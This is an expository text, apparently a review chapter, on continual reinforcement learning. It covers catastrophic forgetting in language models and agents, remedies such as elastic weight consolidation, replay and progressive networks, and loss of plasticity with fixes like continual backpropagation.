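Without the fourth assumption, the learner's data depend on its policy. The mouse in the nest sees the hedge's berry count every morning, whatever it guessed. A foraging mouse that always goes to the hedge gets no data about the oak. It therefore can't improve its estimates for the oak, even though its updates for the hedge keep changing the weights that both sets of estimates share.

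Reward also doesn't specify the right action. The label "hawk" rules out every other answer, whereas a reward of −1 for answering "crow" rules out only "crow". With ten possible labels, nine remain, and an agent that learns from the reward alone has to find the right one by trying them. When the reward comes many steps later, the agent also has to work out which of its actions led to it.

The targets move too, because the target in Q-learning, r + γ max Q(s',a'), includes an estimate that is still changing. An example is a five-step trip from the nest to the oak, with food worth 3 at the end, γ = 0.9 and a table full of zeros. For simplicity, each update closes the whole gap, and the example ignores later trips. On the first trip, only the last step gets a value, which is 3. On the second trip, the step before it gets 2.7, and so on backwards. The target for setting out from the nest is therefore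 0 on the first four trips and 1.97 on the fifth, even though the food is the same every time, whereas a supervised learner's label for that step would have been right from the start.

The data can shift even within one fixed task. A mouse that wanders at first sees the whole wood, but once it knows the way to the oak, it mostly sees that path. Its updates can then make its estimates for the rest of the wood less accurate, and it will need those estimates if it gets lost.

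### Forgetting in language models

Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting in more ways than supervised learning, but in language models it has often caused less. A language model is a policy that takes a prompt as its situation and gives a response as its action. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to copy example responses, usually from people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a reward function scores them. Researchers call data on-policy if the current policy produced them. Most experiments comparing the two methods stop after one or a few new tasks, so they don't measure forgetting over an endless series of tasks.

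Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning under different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and unrelated older ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on the older tasks changed little as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older skills, and the loss was sharpest when the new task was mathematics.

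Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in two families of models. Their supervised examples came from a larger model, and for reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others the model wrote for the same prompt. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement.

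| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
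| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the policy from where it started. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as they differ:

KL(new, old) = Σ new(y) × log[new(y) / old(y)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. Suppose a model must name an even digit and starts with probability 0.6 on "4", 0.2 on "8" and 0.2 on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model gives. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of "4" to "8", the model ends with probability 0.75 on "4" and 0.25 on "8", and the divergence is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. Copying a teacher who always writes "8" also gives the model a perfect score, but the divergence is log 5, or 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised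 conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfectly scoring policy with the smallest divergence.

Their main test used a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd and had also learned to recognise clothing. The divergence on the digits, averaged over the old policy's answers, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The divergence in the formula, which runs in the opposite direction, explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They also worked out which correct labels would keep the digit network closest to its starting policy. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

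Both groups concluded that on-policy data protect old skills. When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy, forgetting stayed about the same in nearly every case. They also ran supervised fine-tuning on fresh responses generated by the current model at the start of each pass through the data, and the model forgot little or nothing.

Other studies found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though from only six runs per combination of model and task. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), divergence was not associated with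 old-task accuracy under GRPO. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found that larger divergence after GRPO generally went with more forgetting in models of 1.2 billion parameters, as measured by their loss on earlier kinds of text, but not consistently in Qwen3 models. Divergence on the new task looks like a useful warning sign of forgetting, but the "empirical forgetting law" that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed is too strong.

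A more serious challenge concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. Chen and colleagues had found that a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model couldn't reach the same score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, lowered both the learning rate and the number of examples per update. In the worst case from Chen and colleagues, Llama 8B on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning then matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task, lower settings reduced the gain in new skill by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 more points of old skill. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that when one model learns from another, the learning rate affects forgetting more than whether the model trains on its own responses or the other model's.

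On-policy data are therefore not necessary for keeping old skills, though they may make it easier. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy variant of fine-tuning tolerated a wider range of settings than ordinary fine-tuning. Their criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best results over many settings, than to comparisons that use one setting per method. For example, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found broader forgetting after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, but used a learning rate 50 times higher for the supervised fine-tuning.

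On-policy data don't always prevent forgetting either. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two models on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. One model's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours strategies that work on the training problems, and that models forget when another task needs a strategy that training has suppressed.

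Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy. One study had used datasets released two to seven years before the model, which might already have been trained on similar material. They trained models that process both images and text on a series of recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found catastrophic forgetting under reinforcement learning too. GRPO's divergence penalty didn't prevent the forgetting, and it slowed learning on the new tasks. They argue that this is because the penalty measures divergence on the current task, while forgetting comes from changes in behaviour on old ones. They prove that the reward lost on an old task can't exceed a constant times the square root of the divergence measured on that task.

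A small divergence on old tasks therefore guarantees little forgetting, but a large divergence doesn't necessarily mean much forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning diverged more from the original model on tests of old skills than the supervised model did, yet kept more of those skills. The experiment used only one 3-billion-parameter model and started reinforcement learning from the supervised version, so it isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. The bound of Luo and colleagues is also hard to use directly for an agent that keeps learning, because measuring divergence on an old task requires examples of that task, which the agent may no longer have.

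## Stability: keeping what was learned

Stability is the ability to keep earlier knowledge and skills while learning new ones. Its best-known failure is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier skill caused by training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. According to *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, standard neural networks are prone to it because they spread what they learn over many units, so the internal patterns for different things overlap. Larger networks, sparser patterns and mixing old examples with new ones reduce the overlap or its effects.

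### Forgetting, interference and changing course

A mouse that stops visiting a hedge when the berries are gone may still remember where they grew. If it goes straight back when the berries return, it had only adapted its behaviour to the season. One can therefore test for forgetting by restoring the old conditions and checking whether the agent does as well as before. The test is fair only if the agent can tell that the old conditions are back. Otherwise it may fail at first even though it still has the skill.

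*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply during a task switch and later recovers. A single test at the end of training would miss the drop.

Forgetting also differs from interference, which occurs when tasks help or hinder each other within one network. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with driving. Interference may make it hard to learn to drive on the left while also learning to drive on the right, whereas forgetting is losing the ability to drive over years without a car.

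An experiment with three tasks in 3D mazes separated interference between tasks from forgetting. One network trained on all three tasks at once did about as well as three separate networks, so the tasks barely interfered. When a network was trained on the same tasks in turn, its average reward was 55% to 62% of that of the separate networks. Since one network had enough capacity for all three tasks, the loss came from training on them in sequence.

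### Measuring what remains

Let p(i,j) be an agent's score on task j, between 0 and 1, after it has trained on tasks 1 to i. With N tasks in total, Pan and colleagues give these standard measures:

- average performance = average of p(N,j) over all N tasks
- forgetting = average of max(p(j,j) − p(N,j), 0) over all tasks but the last
- backward transfer = average of p(N,j) − p(j,j) over the same tasks

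Here are some invented scores for a mouse that learns to find food in a hedge, then an oak, then a barn:

| Trained on | Hedge | Oak | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hedge, oak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hedge, oak, barn | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Average performance is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.8. The mouse lost 0.3 on the hedge. It gained 0.1 on the oak while learning the barn. Forgetting is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15, because the formula counts a gain as zero. Backward transfer counts the gain, so it is (−0.3 + 0.1)/2 = −0.1.

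Forward transfer measures whether earlier learning speeds up later learning. For each task, one compares the agent's average score during training, A, with the average score B of a fresh agent given the same amount of training:

forward transfer = (A − B)/(1 − B)

If the experienced mouse averages 0.6 while learning the barn and a novice averages 0.5, forward transfer is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The experienced mouse closed a fifth of the gap between the novice's average and a perfect average of 1.

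Definitions vary between benchmarks. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) subtracts gains from losses and averages over all N tasks, which gives 0.067 for the mouse instead of 0.15. In this benchmark, one of the most widely used, a simulated robot arm learns 10 tasks, such as hammering, closing a window and unplugging a peg. The main sequence goes through the 10 tasks twice, with a million steps of training on each task each time.

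A good forgetting score can also be meaningless on its own. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one baseline forgot little because it had learned almost nothing. Interpreting a forgetting score therefore requires looking at average performance too.

### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduces forgetting by penalizing changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues took the idea from the brain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). When a mouse learns a skill, some of the spines on its neurons that receive signals grow and stay enlarged for months. If experimenters erase those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

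After task A, the network has weights θ*. While it trains on task B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. The sum pulls each weight back towards its old value, like a spring. Fᵢ sets the stiffness of each spring, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of the weights given both tasks depends on how well they fit task B and how probable they were given task A. The probability given task A contains all the information that task provides about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centred on θ*, with a separate width for each weight. The penalty is quadratic because the logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic.

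Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's output with respect to weight i. If a small change to weight i would barely alter the output on task A, Fᵢ is close to zero and the weight can change freely.

EWC fixes the forgetting in the earlier example of a mouse that guesses the number of berries as b + c × winter. After the first summer, b = 1 and c = 0. In summer c has no effect on the guess, so its Fisher value is 0, while the value for b is 1. In winter, when the right answer is 0, the loss is (b + c)² + (λ/2)(b − 1)². For any positive λ, this is lowest at b = 1 and c = −1, which gives the right answer in both seasons. If we protected both weights equally, with λ = 2, the mouse would guess 0.67 in summer and 0.33 in winter. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same problem in a network that classified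 digits. With equal protection, the network couldn't learn the second task properly, but with EWC it learned the second and kept the first.

The next test of EWC used Atari games. Each agent played ten games in random order, sometimes returning to earlier ones. A score of 1 on a game meant human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned several, though its total was lower than that of ten separate networks. Besides EWC, the agent had help from a network about four times the usual size, a separate model that recognised which game was on, and a short-term store of experience for each recognised game. EWC's penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames of play.

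In a further test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only to weights that the Fisher values marked as irrelevant, which should have done no harm. The agent's score dropped anyway, which suggests that EWC fell short because it treated some important weights as safe to change.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the original paper's supervised experiments in a paper of the same title, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows the learning of new tasks. *Hidden Markov Neural Networks* objects that EWC and similar methods have no way to discard outdated information.

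### Replaying old experience

An agent can keep practising what it has learned instead of protecting weights. Brains seem to do this during rest and sleep, when the hippocampus, a region that learns quickly, replays patterns of activity from waking hours. Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025), in *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this replay moves memories into longer-term storage in the neocortex and protects them from loss.

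Rolnick and colleagues built an agent called CLEAR on this principle. Half of its training data is new and half comes from a buffer of past experience. The old data come from an out-of-date policy, so the algorithm weights each stored action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old policy, up to a cap.

CLEAR also trains the network to imitate its past self on the old data. Let μ be the policy that the agent had when it stored the experience, π its current policy, and V its estimate of value. The two cloning losses are

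policy cloning = Σ μ(a|s) log[μ(a|s)/π(a|s)]

value cloning = [V_now(s) − V_then(s)]²

where the sum runs over all actions a. Suppose a mouse used to go left from its nest nine times in ten and now does so half the time. The policy-cloning loss is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If the probability of going left falls to 0.01, the loss rises to 3.82, so the penalty is severe when the agent all but abandons something it used to do. Luo and colleagues attribute catastrophic forgetting to changes in a model's behaviour on old tasks, and those are the changes that CLEAR's cloning terms penalise.

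The table shows average reward over the whole of training on the three maze tasks:

| Training | Exploring | Collecting | Finding keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In turn, no remedy | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| In turn, CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
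| In turn, CLEAR with replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR recovers most of the loss, mainly through replay, but training on new data also matters. When Rolnick and colleagues introduced a fourth task at different points in training, CLEAR learned it equally well each time. An agent trained only on replay learned the task more slowly the later it was introduced, because the task made up a smaller share of the buffer.

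The buffer needn't hold everything. In a run of 900 million frames, a buffer holding a random sample of 5 million led to only slightly more forgetting than one holding 450 million. But replay has worked less well for other agents. *CRoSS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, tested a version of Q-learning on reaching tasks that it could solve one at a time. Buffers of 10,000 and 20,000 experiences only delayed the forgetting. Those buffers are far smaller than CLEAR's, and the agent didn't use cloning, so the two results don't conflict.

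Replaying all past experience doesn't always prevent forgetting. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, studied agents that learn a model of the world and train their policy on imagined experience from it. With every past experience in the buffer, the model still predicted rewards on old tasks accurately, but the policy had collapsed. Further reinforcement learning on imagined experience restored a lost skill in none of three runs, while having the agent copy its best imagined behaviour restored it in all three. The sample is small, but the result fits with CLEAR's gains from cloning and suggests that stored knowledge doesn't help unless training turns it back into behaviour.

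Old experience can also be out of date. If someone has cut down a hedge, replaying trips to it teaches the mouse to go to the wrong place. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, changed the friction and joint damping of a simulated running robot halfway through training. A common method, which replays the most surprising experiences, can fail after such a change because the old experiences that no longer apply are the surprising ones. Their method, DEER, detects the change from the rewards and estimates how much each old experience's value has shifted. If the shift is d, the experience gets priority 2/(1 + e^|d|), which is 1 for no shift and 0.24 for a shift of 2. After the largest change, DEER earned a reward of 9,856 per episode, compared with 5,204 for the common method. With no change, the two performed about equally.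 The old conditions never returned, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot trained with DEER could still handle them.

### Adding a network for each task

The surest way not to overwrite a weight is to stop training it. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) give the agent a new network, called a column, for each task and freeze all the earlier ones. The new column can read what the old ones compute. The output of layer i in column k is

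hᵢ(k) = f( Wᵢ(k) hᵢ₋₁(k) + Σ Uᵢ(k,j) hᵢ₋₁(j) )

The sum runs over all earlier columns j. W holds the column's own weights, U holds the weights of the sideways links, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Because training changes only the new W and U, the agent can't forget an old task.

The links also let a progressive network reuse old skills. Rusu and colleagues scored learning on a new game as a percentage of a fresh network's result. On 3D maze games, progressive networks averaged 491%, compared with 235% for retraining an old network on the new game. A few games account for most of that difference, since the medians were 115% and 112%. On Atari games, a two-column network scored 132% and retraining scored 133%. Progressive networks therefore didn't consistently learn faster than retrained ones, but retraining destroys the old skill.

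The drawback is size, because each column needs links to all earlier ones. With 10 tasks there are 45 sets of links, and with 20 there are 190. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) makes each set smaller by replacing a d × d matrix with two thin ones that have 2rd entries in total. With d = 256 and r = 8, that is 4,096 entries instead of 65,536. It also adds gates that can close off links to unrelated tasks, because those links may make the new task harder to learn than it would be from scratch.

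Modular methods divide the agent's knowledge into reusable parts. Pan and colleagues describe CompoNet, in which each new module learns which earlier modules' outputs to use, so the total size grows only linearly with the number of tasks. PackNet keeps the network at a fixed size. After each task, it freezes the weights that task needs and leaves the rest for later tasks, until no free weights remain.

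### Costs and current results

The main examples of each approach need different resources:

| Method | Extra memory | Extra computation | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Two numbers per weight | Fisher values at each switch | When a task ends |
| CLEAR | A buffer of past experience | Training on old data as well as new | Nothing about tasks |
| Progressive networks | A new column and links for each task | Running the earlier columns too | When a task ends, and which task it faces now |

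An agent can sometimes work out the task information for itself, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent did. Giving that agent the true task labels improved its score only modestly. Zuffer and colleagues point out a further drawback of replay in fields such as healthcare, where storing old data can threaten privacy. Pan and colleagues rate replay as moderate at handling long sequences of tasks and EWC as poor, although EWC needs little memory. The field has no standard measure of this ability, so these ratings are informed judgements.

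On benchmarks that tell the agent which task it faces, forward transfer is now harder to achieve than preventing forgetting. PackNet reached an average success rate of 0.80 on Continual World with a forgetting score of 0.00, but its forward transfer was only 0.19. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that a good method should reach at least 0.46, the score an agent could get by starting each task from the single earlier task that helped most. In the 2026 experiments of *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, PackNet again had a forgetting score of 0, but the paper's new method, FAME, had higher average performance and forward transfer.

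The problem is much harder without this help. Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent can look stable because it has stopped learning, replays everything or keeps a separate model for each task. They want an agent that stays stable with limited resources, in a single life without resets or task labels. They list ten abilities such an agent should have, and know of no published evaluation that shows all ten in one agent. Researchers can't yet predict well which skills are likely to be forgotten. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody had yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between tasks.

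### When remembering doesn't pay

These methods all assume that old skills are worth keeping. Khetarpal and colleagues question this for the common test in which an agent trains on each task once and is then tested on all of them. An agent that learns only from its data has seen no evidence that an old task will return, so its rewards give it no incentive to stay good at that task. They give the example of someone who has stopped playing tennis and loses nothing by getting worse at it unless they play again.

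I think this objection is correct. In EWC, for example, the designer chooses λ, the weight given to old tasks, knowing that the agent will be tested on those tasks. The agent's rewards don't determine λ. The designer also chooses CLEAR's cloning terms.

Khetarpal and colleagues also give the main reply, which is that some of the future will probably resemble the past, so an agent should care about past situations in proportion to how common they will be. Whether a task is worth remembering then depends on how soon it returns and how hard it is to relearn. Suppose a mouse gets 0.01 fewer berries per trip if it remembers the way to the oak, because it learns other things more slowly, and would lose 30 berries relearning the way if it forgot. If the oak bears fruit again after 1,000 trips, the mouse loses 10 berries by remembering and saves 30. If it takes 5,000 trips, the mouse loses 50, so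 remembering isn't worthwhile. A mouse that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per trip should forget in both cases, because 30 berries a thousand trips away are worth about 0.001 berries to it now, while the discounted loss from remembering is about 1 berry.

Fast relearning can make up for forgetting. When Rolnick and colleagues compared methods on Atari games, an agent with no protection against forgetting forgot badly, but it recovered its skill so quickly when a game returned that it collected more total reward than the EWC agent on some games.

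At the other extreme, a mouse that forgets how to hide from an owl may not get a chance to relearn. Rare dangers are therefore a strong reason to build in some memory that recent rewards don't justify. The usual measures could miss such a loss, because an agent could lose a safe habit while still earning as much reward as before. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) measures forgetting by reward or success rate and tracks safety costs separately, and only the safety costs would reveal the lost habit.

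Old skills may also help with new tasks, even if the old tasks never return. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore want the field to focus more on this benefit, called forward transfer. In their tests, training on one robot task rarely made another harder to learn and often made it easier. The benefit varied more with the new task than with the old one, which suggests that much of it came from general skills such as moving the arm. This is a stronger reason to keep general skills than to keep every detail of a specific task such as hammering.

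Remembering can be harmful. Rolnick and colleagues note that an agent that keeps imitating its old policy may do worse if the actions available in a task change, and that such cases may call for algorithms that forget selectively. Meinert and colleagues include choosing "what to preserve or release" among their ten abilities. If a mouse's hedge is gone for good, the mouse gains nothing by protecting the weights that led it there, and it may need them to learn where the food is now.

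## Plasticity: staying able to learn

Plasticity is the ability to learn from new experience. Over long training, a network can gradually lose plasticity, learning new tasks more slowly, less well or not at all. Loss of plasticity and catastrophic forgetting can each occur without the other. For example, a mouse that remembers every old route but can't learn the way to a new oak after a hundred trips has lost plasticity without forgetting anything. Researchers can test for loss of plasticity by training a network on a new task no harder than the early ones and checking whether it learns the new task as well as it learned those.

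*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), by Abel, Bowling and colleagues, formally defines plasticity as how far an agent's observations influence its actions. A mouse that follows the fixed rule "change sides after an empty trip" has plasticity in this sense, because what it finds on one trip determines where it goes on the next, even if it cannot learn any other rule. In research on loss of plasticity, the word instead refers to whether training can still improve the network.

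### How researchers found the problem

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in small neural networks around 2000, and researchers in deep reinforcement learning rediscovered it about two decades later. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues reported a "primacy bias", in which agents learned too much from their earliest experience, collected when their policies were still poor, and made too little use of later experience. Periodically resetting the weights helped. In 2023, Sokar and colleagues described dormant neurons, units whose output stays close to zero for almost every input, and found that their share grew during training. The same year, Abbas and colleagues trained agents on a repeating cycle of Atari games, and the agents' scores fell over successive rounds. Forgetting alone wouldn't explain that decline, because the agents could practise each game again when it returned.

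The most systematic demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They paired up the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to make thousands of tasks such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 pictures, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. Early on, networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had fallen at every learning rate to around or below that of a linear network, which can only take weighted sums of the pixels. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones, so the networks had become worse at learning.

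A second test used CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, while still training on the old ones to limit forgetting. Because the task gets harder as classes are added, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with a fresh one trained on the same classes. Earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the experienced network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's.

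The problem was worse for a simulated ant-like robot that earned reward for moving forward efficiently. Dohare and colleagues trained it with PPO and changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so it repeatedly had to relearn how to walk. Over 100 runs, PPO did well on average until the first change and then steadily got worse. PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same, though the agent's data still shifted as its policy changed. Average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode.

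### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues point out that only the weights differ between a network facing its first task and the same network facing its thousandth. The weights start out small, random and varied, and training gradually removes these properties.

One result is that some units become inactive. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − 5), where x is always between 0 and 1. Its output is zero for every input, and slightly changing the 2 or the 5 leaves it at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes the unit. When Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits, up to 25% of units became inactive.

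A ReLU unit can also be active for every input. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) point out in *Load Balancing Neurons* that such a unit just passes on its weighted sum. It still receives gradients, but it no longer adds any nonlinearity to the network.

Weights also tend to grow. Large weights can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. They also slow learning in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by c leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by c. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) therefore describes an effective learning rate, α/‖θ‖, where α is the learning rate setting and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, so doubling the weights halves the effective rate.

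A third change is a fall in the variety of the units' outputs. If one records the outputs of a layer's units for many examples, the singular values of the resulting table show how much of it lies along each of several independent directions. With pₖ as the k-th singular value's share of their total, Dohare and colleagues measure

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one value accounts for 97% of the total and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, so the layer does little more than a single unit could. Such a layer may be adequate for the current task but a poor starting point for learning the next.

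Lewandowski and colleagues proposed loss of curvature as another cause of lost plasticity. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. They argued that networks gradually run out of directions in which changing the weights can usefully reduce the error. Tang and colleagues studied churn, which is how much an update on some examples changes the network's outputs for others. In 2025 they reported that reducing churn also reduced loss of plasticity.

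None of these changes explains every case. Dohare and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased the loss of plasticity without worsening dead units, weight size or effective rank. Robine and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 the networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weights, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across eight methods. A dormant unit gets no gradient, so a penalty on large weights shrinks its weights unopposed. Lillo and Cheney (*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, 2025) adopt the view of Lyle and colleagues that several partly independent mechanisms can each cause the loss of plasticity. If so, a remedy that works on one benchmark may fail on another.

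### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the gradient for every weight. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, takes an ordinary gradient step and then does the following in each hidden layer:

1. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output, and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w.
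2. It adds one to every unit's age and sets aside units that haven't passed the maturity threshold, which is 100 updates on ImageNet and 1,000 on CIFAR-100.
3. It multiplies the number of remaining units by a small replacement rate and adds the result to a counter. When the counter exceeds 1, the algorithm subtracts 1 and selects the mature unit with the lowest utility.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, drawn as they were before training, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

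For example, a unit with output 0.5 and outgoing weights 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. On CIFAR-100, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, which gives 0.00512 replacements per update, or about one every 200 updates.

A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's output at first. But its utility also starts at zero, so without the age threshold the algorithm might replace it immediately. Even if the unit contributed 0.3 on every step, its utility would reach only about 0.19 after 100 steps.

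Dohare and colleagues found that continual backpropagation did best on ImageNet, removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and left little or none on the ant task. They compared it with L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero by penalising their squares, and with shrink and perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights. Both reduced the loss of plasticity in many cases. On the ant task with fixed friction, however, L2 made the weights so small that the agent couldn't stick to good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, continual backpropagation also needed some L2, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings.

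Several popular tools reduced plasticity, including Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. On the scrambled digits, Adam caused a catastrophic loss of plasticity, and the share of dead units soon reached about 60%. Its running averages can also go out of date when the task changes. Tuning Adam differently helped on the ant task but didn't prevent the decline.

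### Keeping units active

Replacing units repairs the damage after it has happened, while Robine and colleagues try to prevent it by controlling each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which the unit is active. Their method adds an offset to each unit's weighted sum and adjusts this offset without gradient descent. After each batch of examples, it raises the offset by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below a target range and lowers it by 0.001 if the rate is above the range.

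The argument for a target of 50% is that a unit's on-or-off state is most informative when the unit is active half the time. It then carries one bit of information about the input, while a unit that is active 99% of the time carries about 0.08 bits. But this reasoning applies to each unit separately, and fifty units that always switch on and off together carry no more information than one.

Their comparison also tests the older remedies on both benchmarks. The methods in the table include an L2 penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's weighted sum using its average and spread over a batch. ReDo, from Sokar and colleagues, reinitialises dormant units. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over the last tasks.

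| Method | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation and L2 only | 88.8 | 74.4 |
| With ReDo | 88.7 | 72.7 |
| With shrink and perturb | 88.7 | 75.5 |
| With continual backpropagation | 89.3 | 76.7 |
| With firing-rate control at 50% | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Fresh network for each set of classes | – | 76.6 |

Without any of these additions, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 79.0%. An L2 penalty alone raised it to 88.6%, and continual backpropagation alone to 88.8%. The new algorithm's advantage over a much older and simpler method therefore shrank to 0.2 points. One reason is that Robine and colleagues did not apply the L2 penalty to biases, the constants added to each unit's weighted sum. They say this was necessary for L2 to work well. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary training already included L2, continual backpropagation still gained 2.3 points.

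Firing-rate control has limits too. The best result on ImageNet, 91.2%, came from L2 with layer normalisation, which rescales signals across the units of a layer. Robine and colleagues had removed the normalisation's usual learned scale and shift. That network's firing rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and forcing them all to 50% lowered the result by 0.53 points. Equal firing rates are therefore not necessary for high plasticity.

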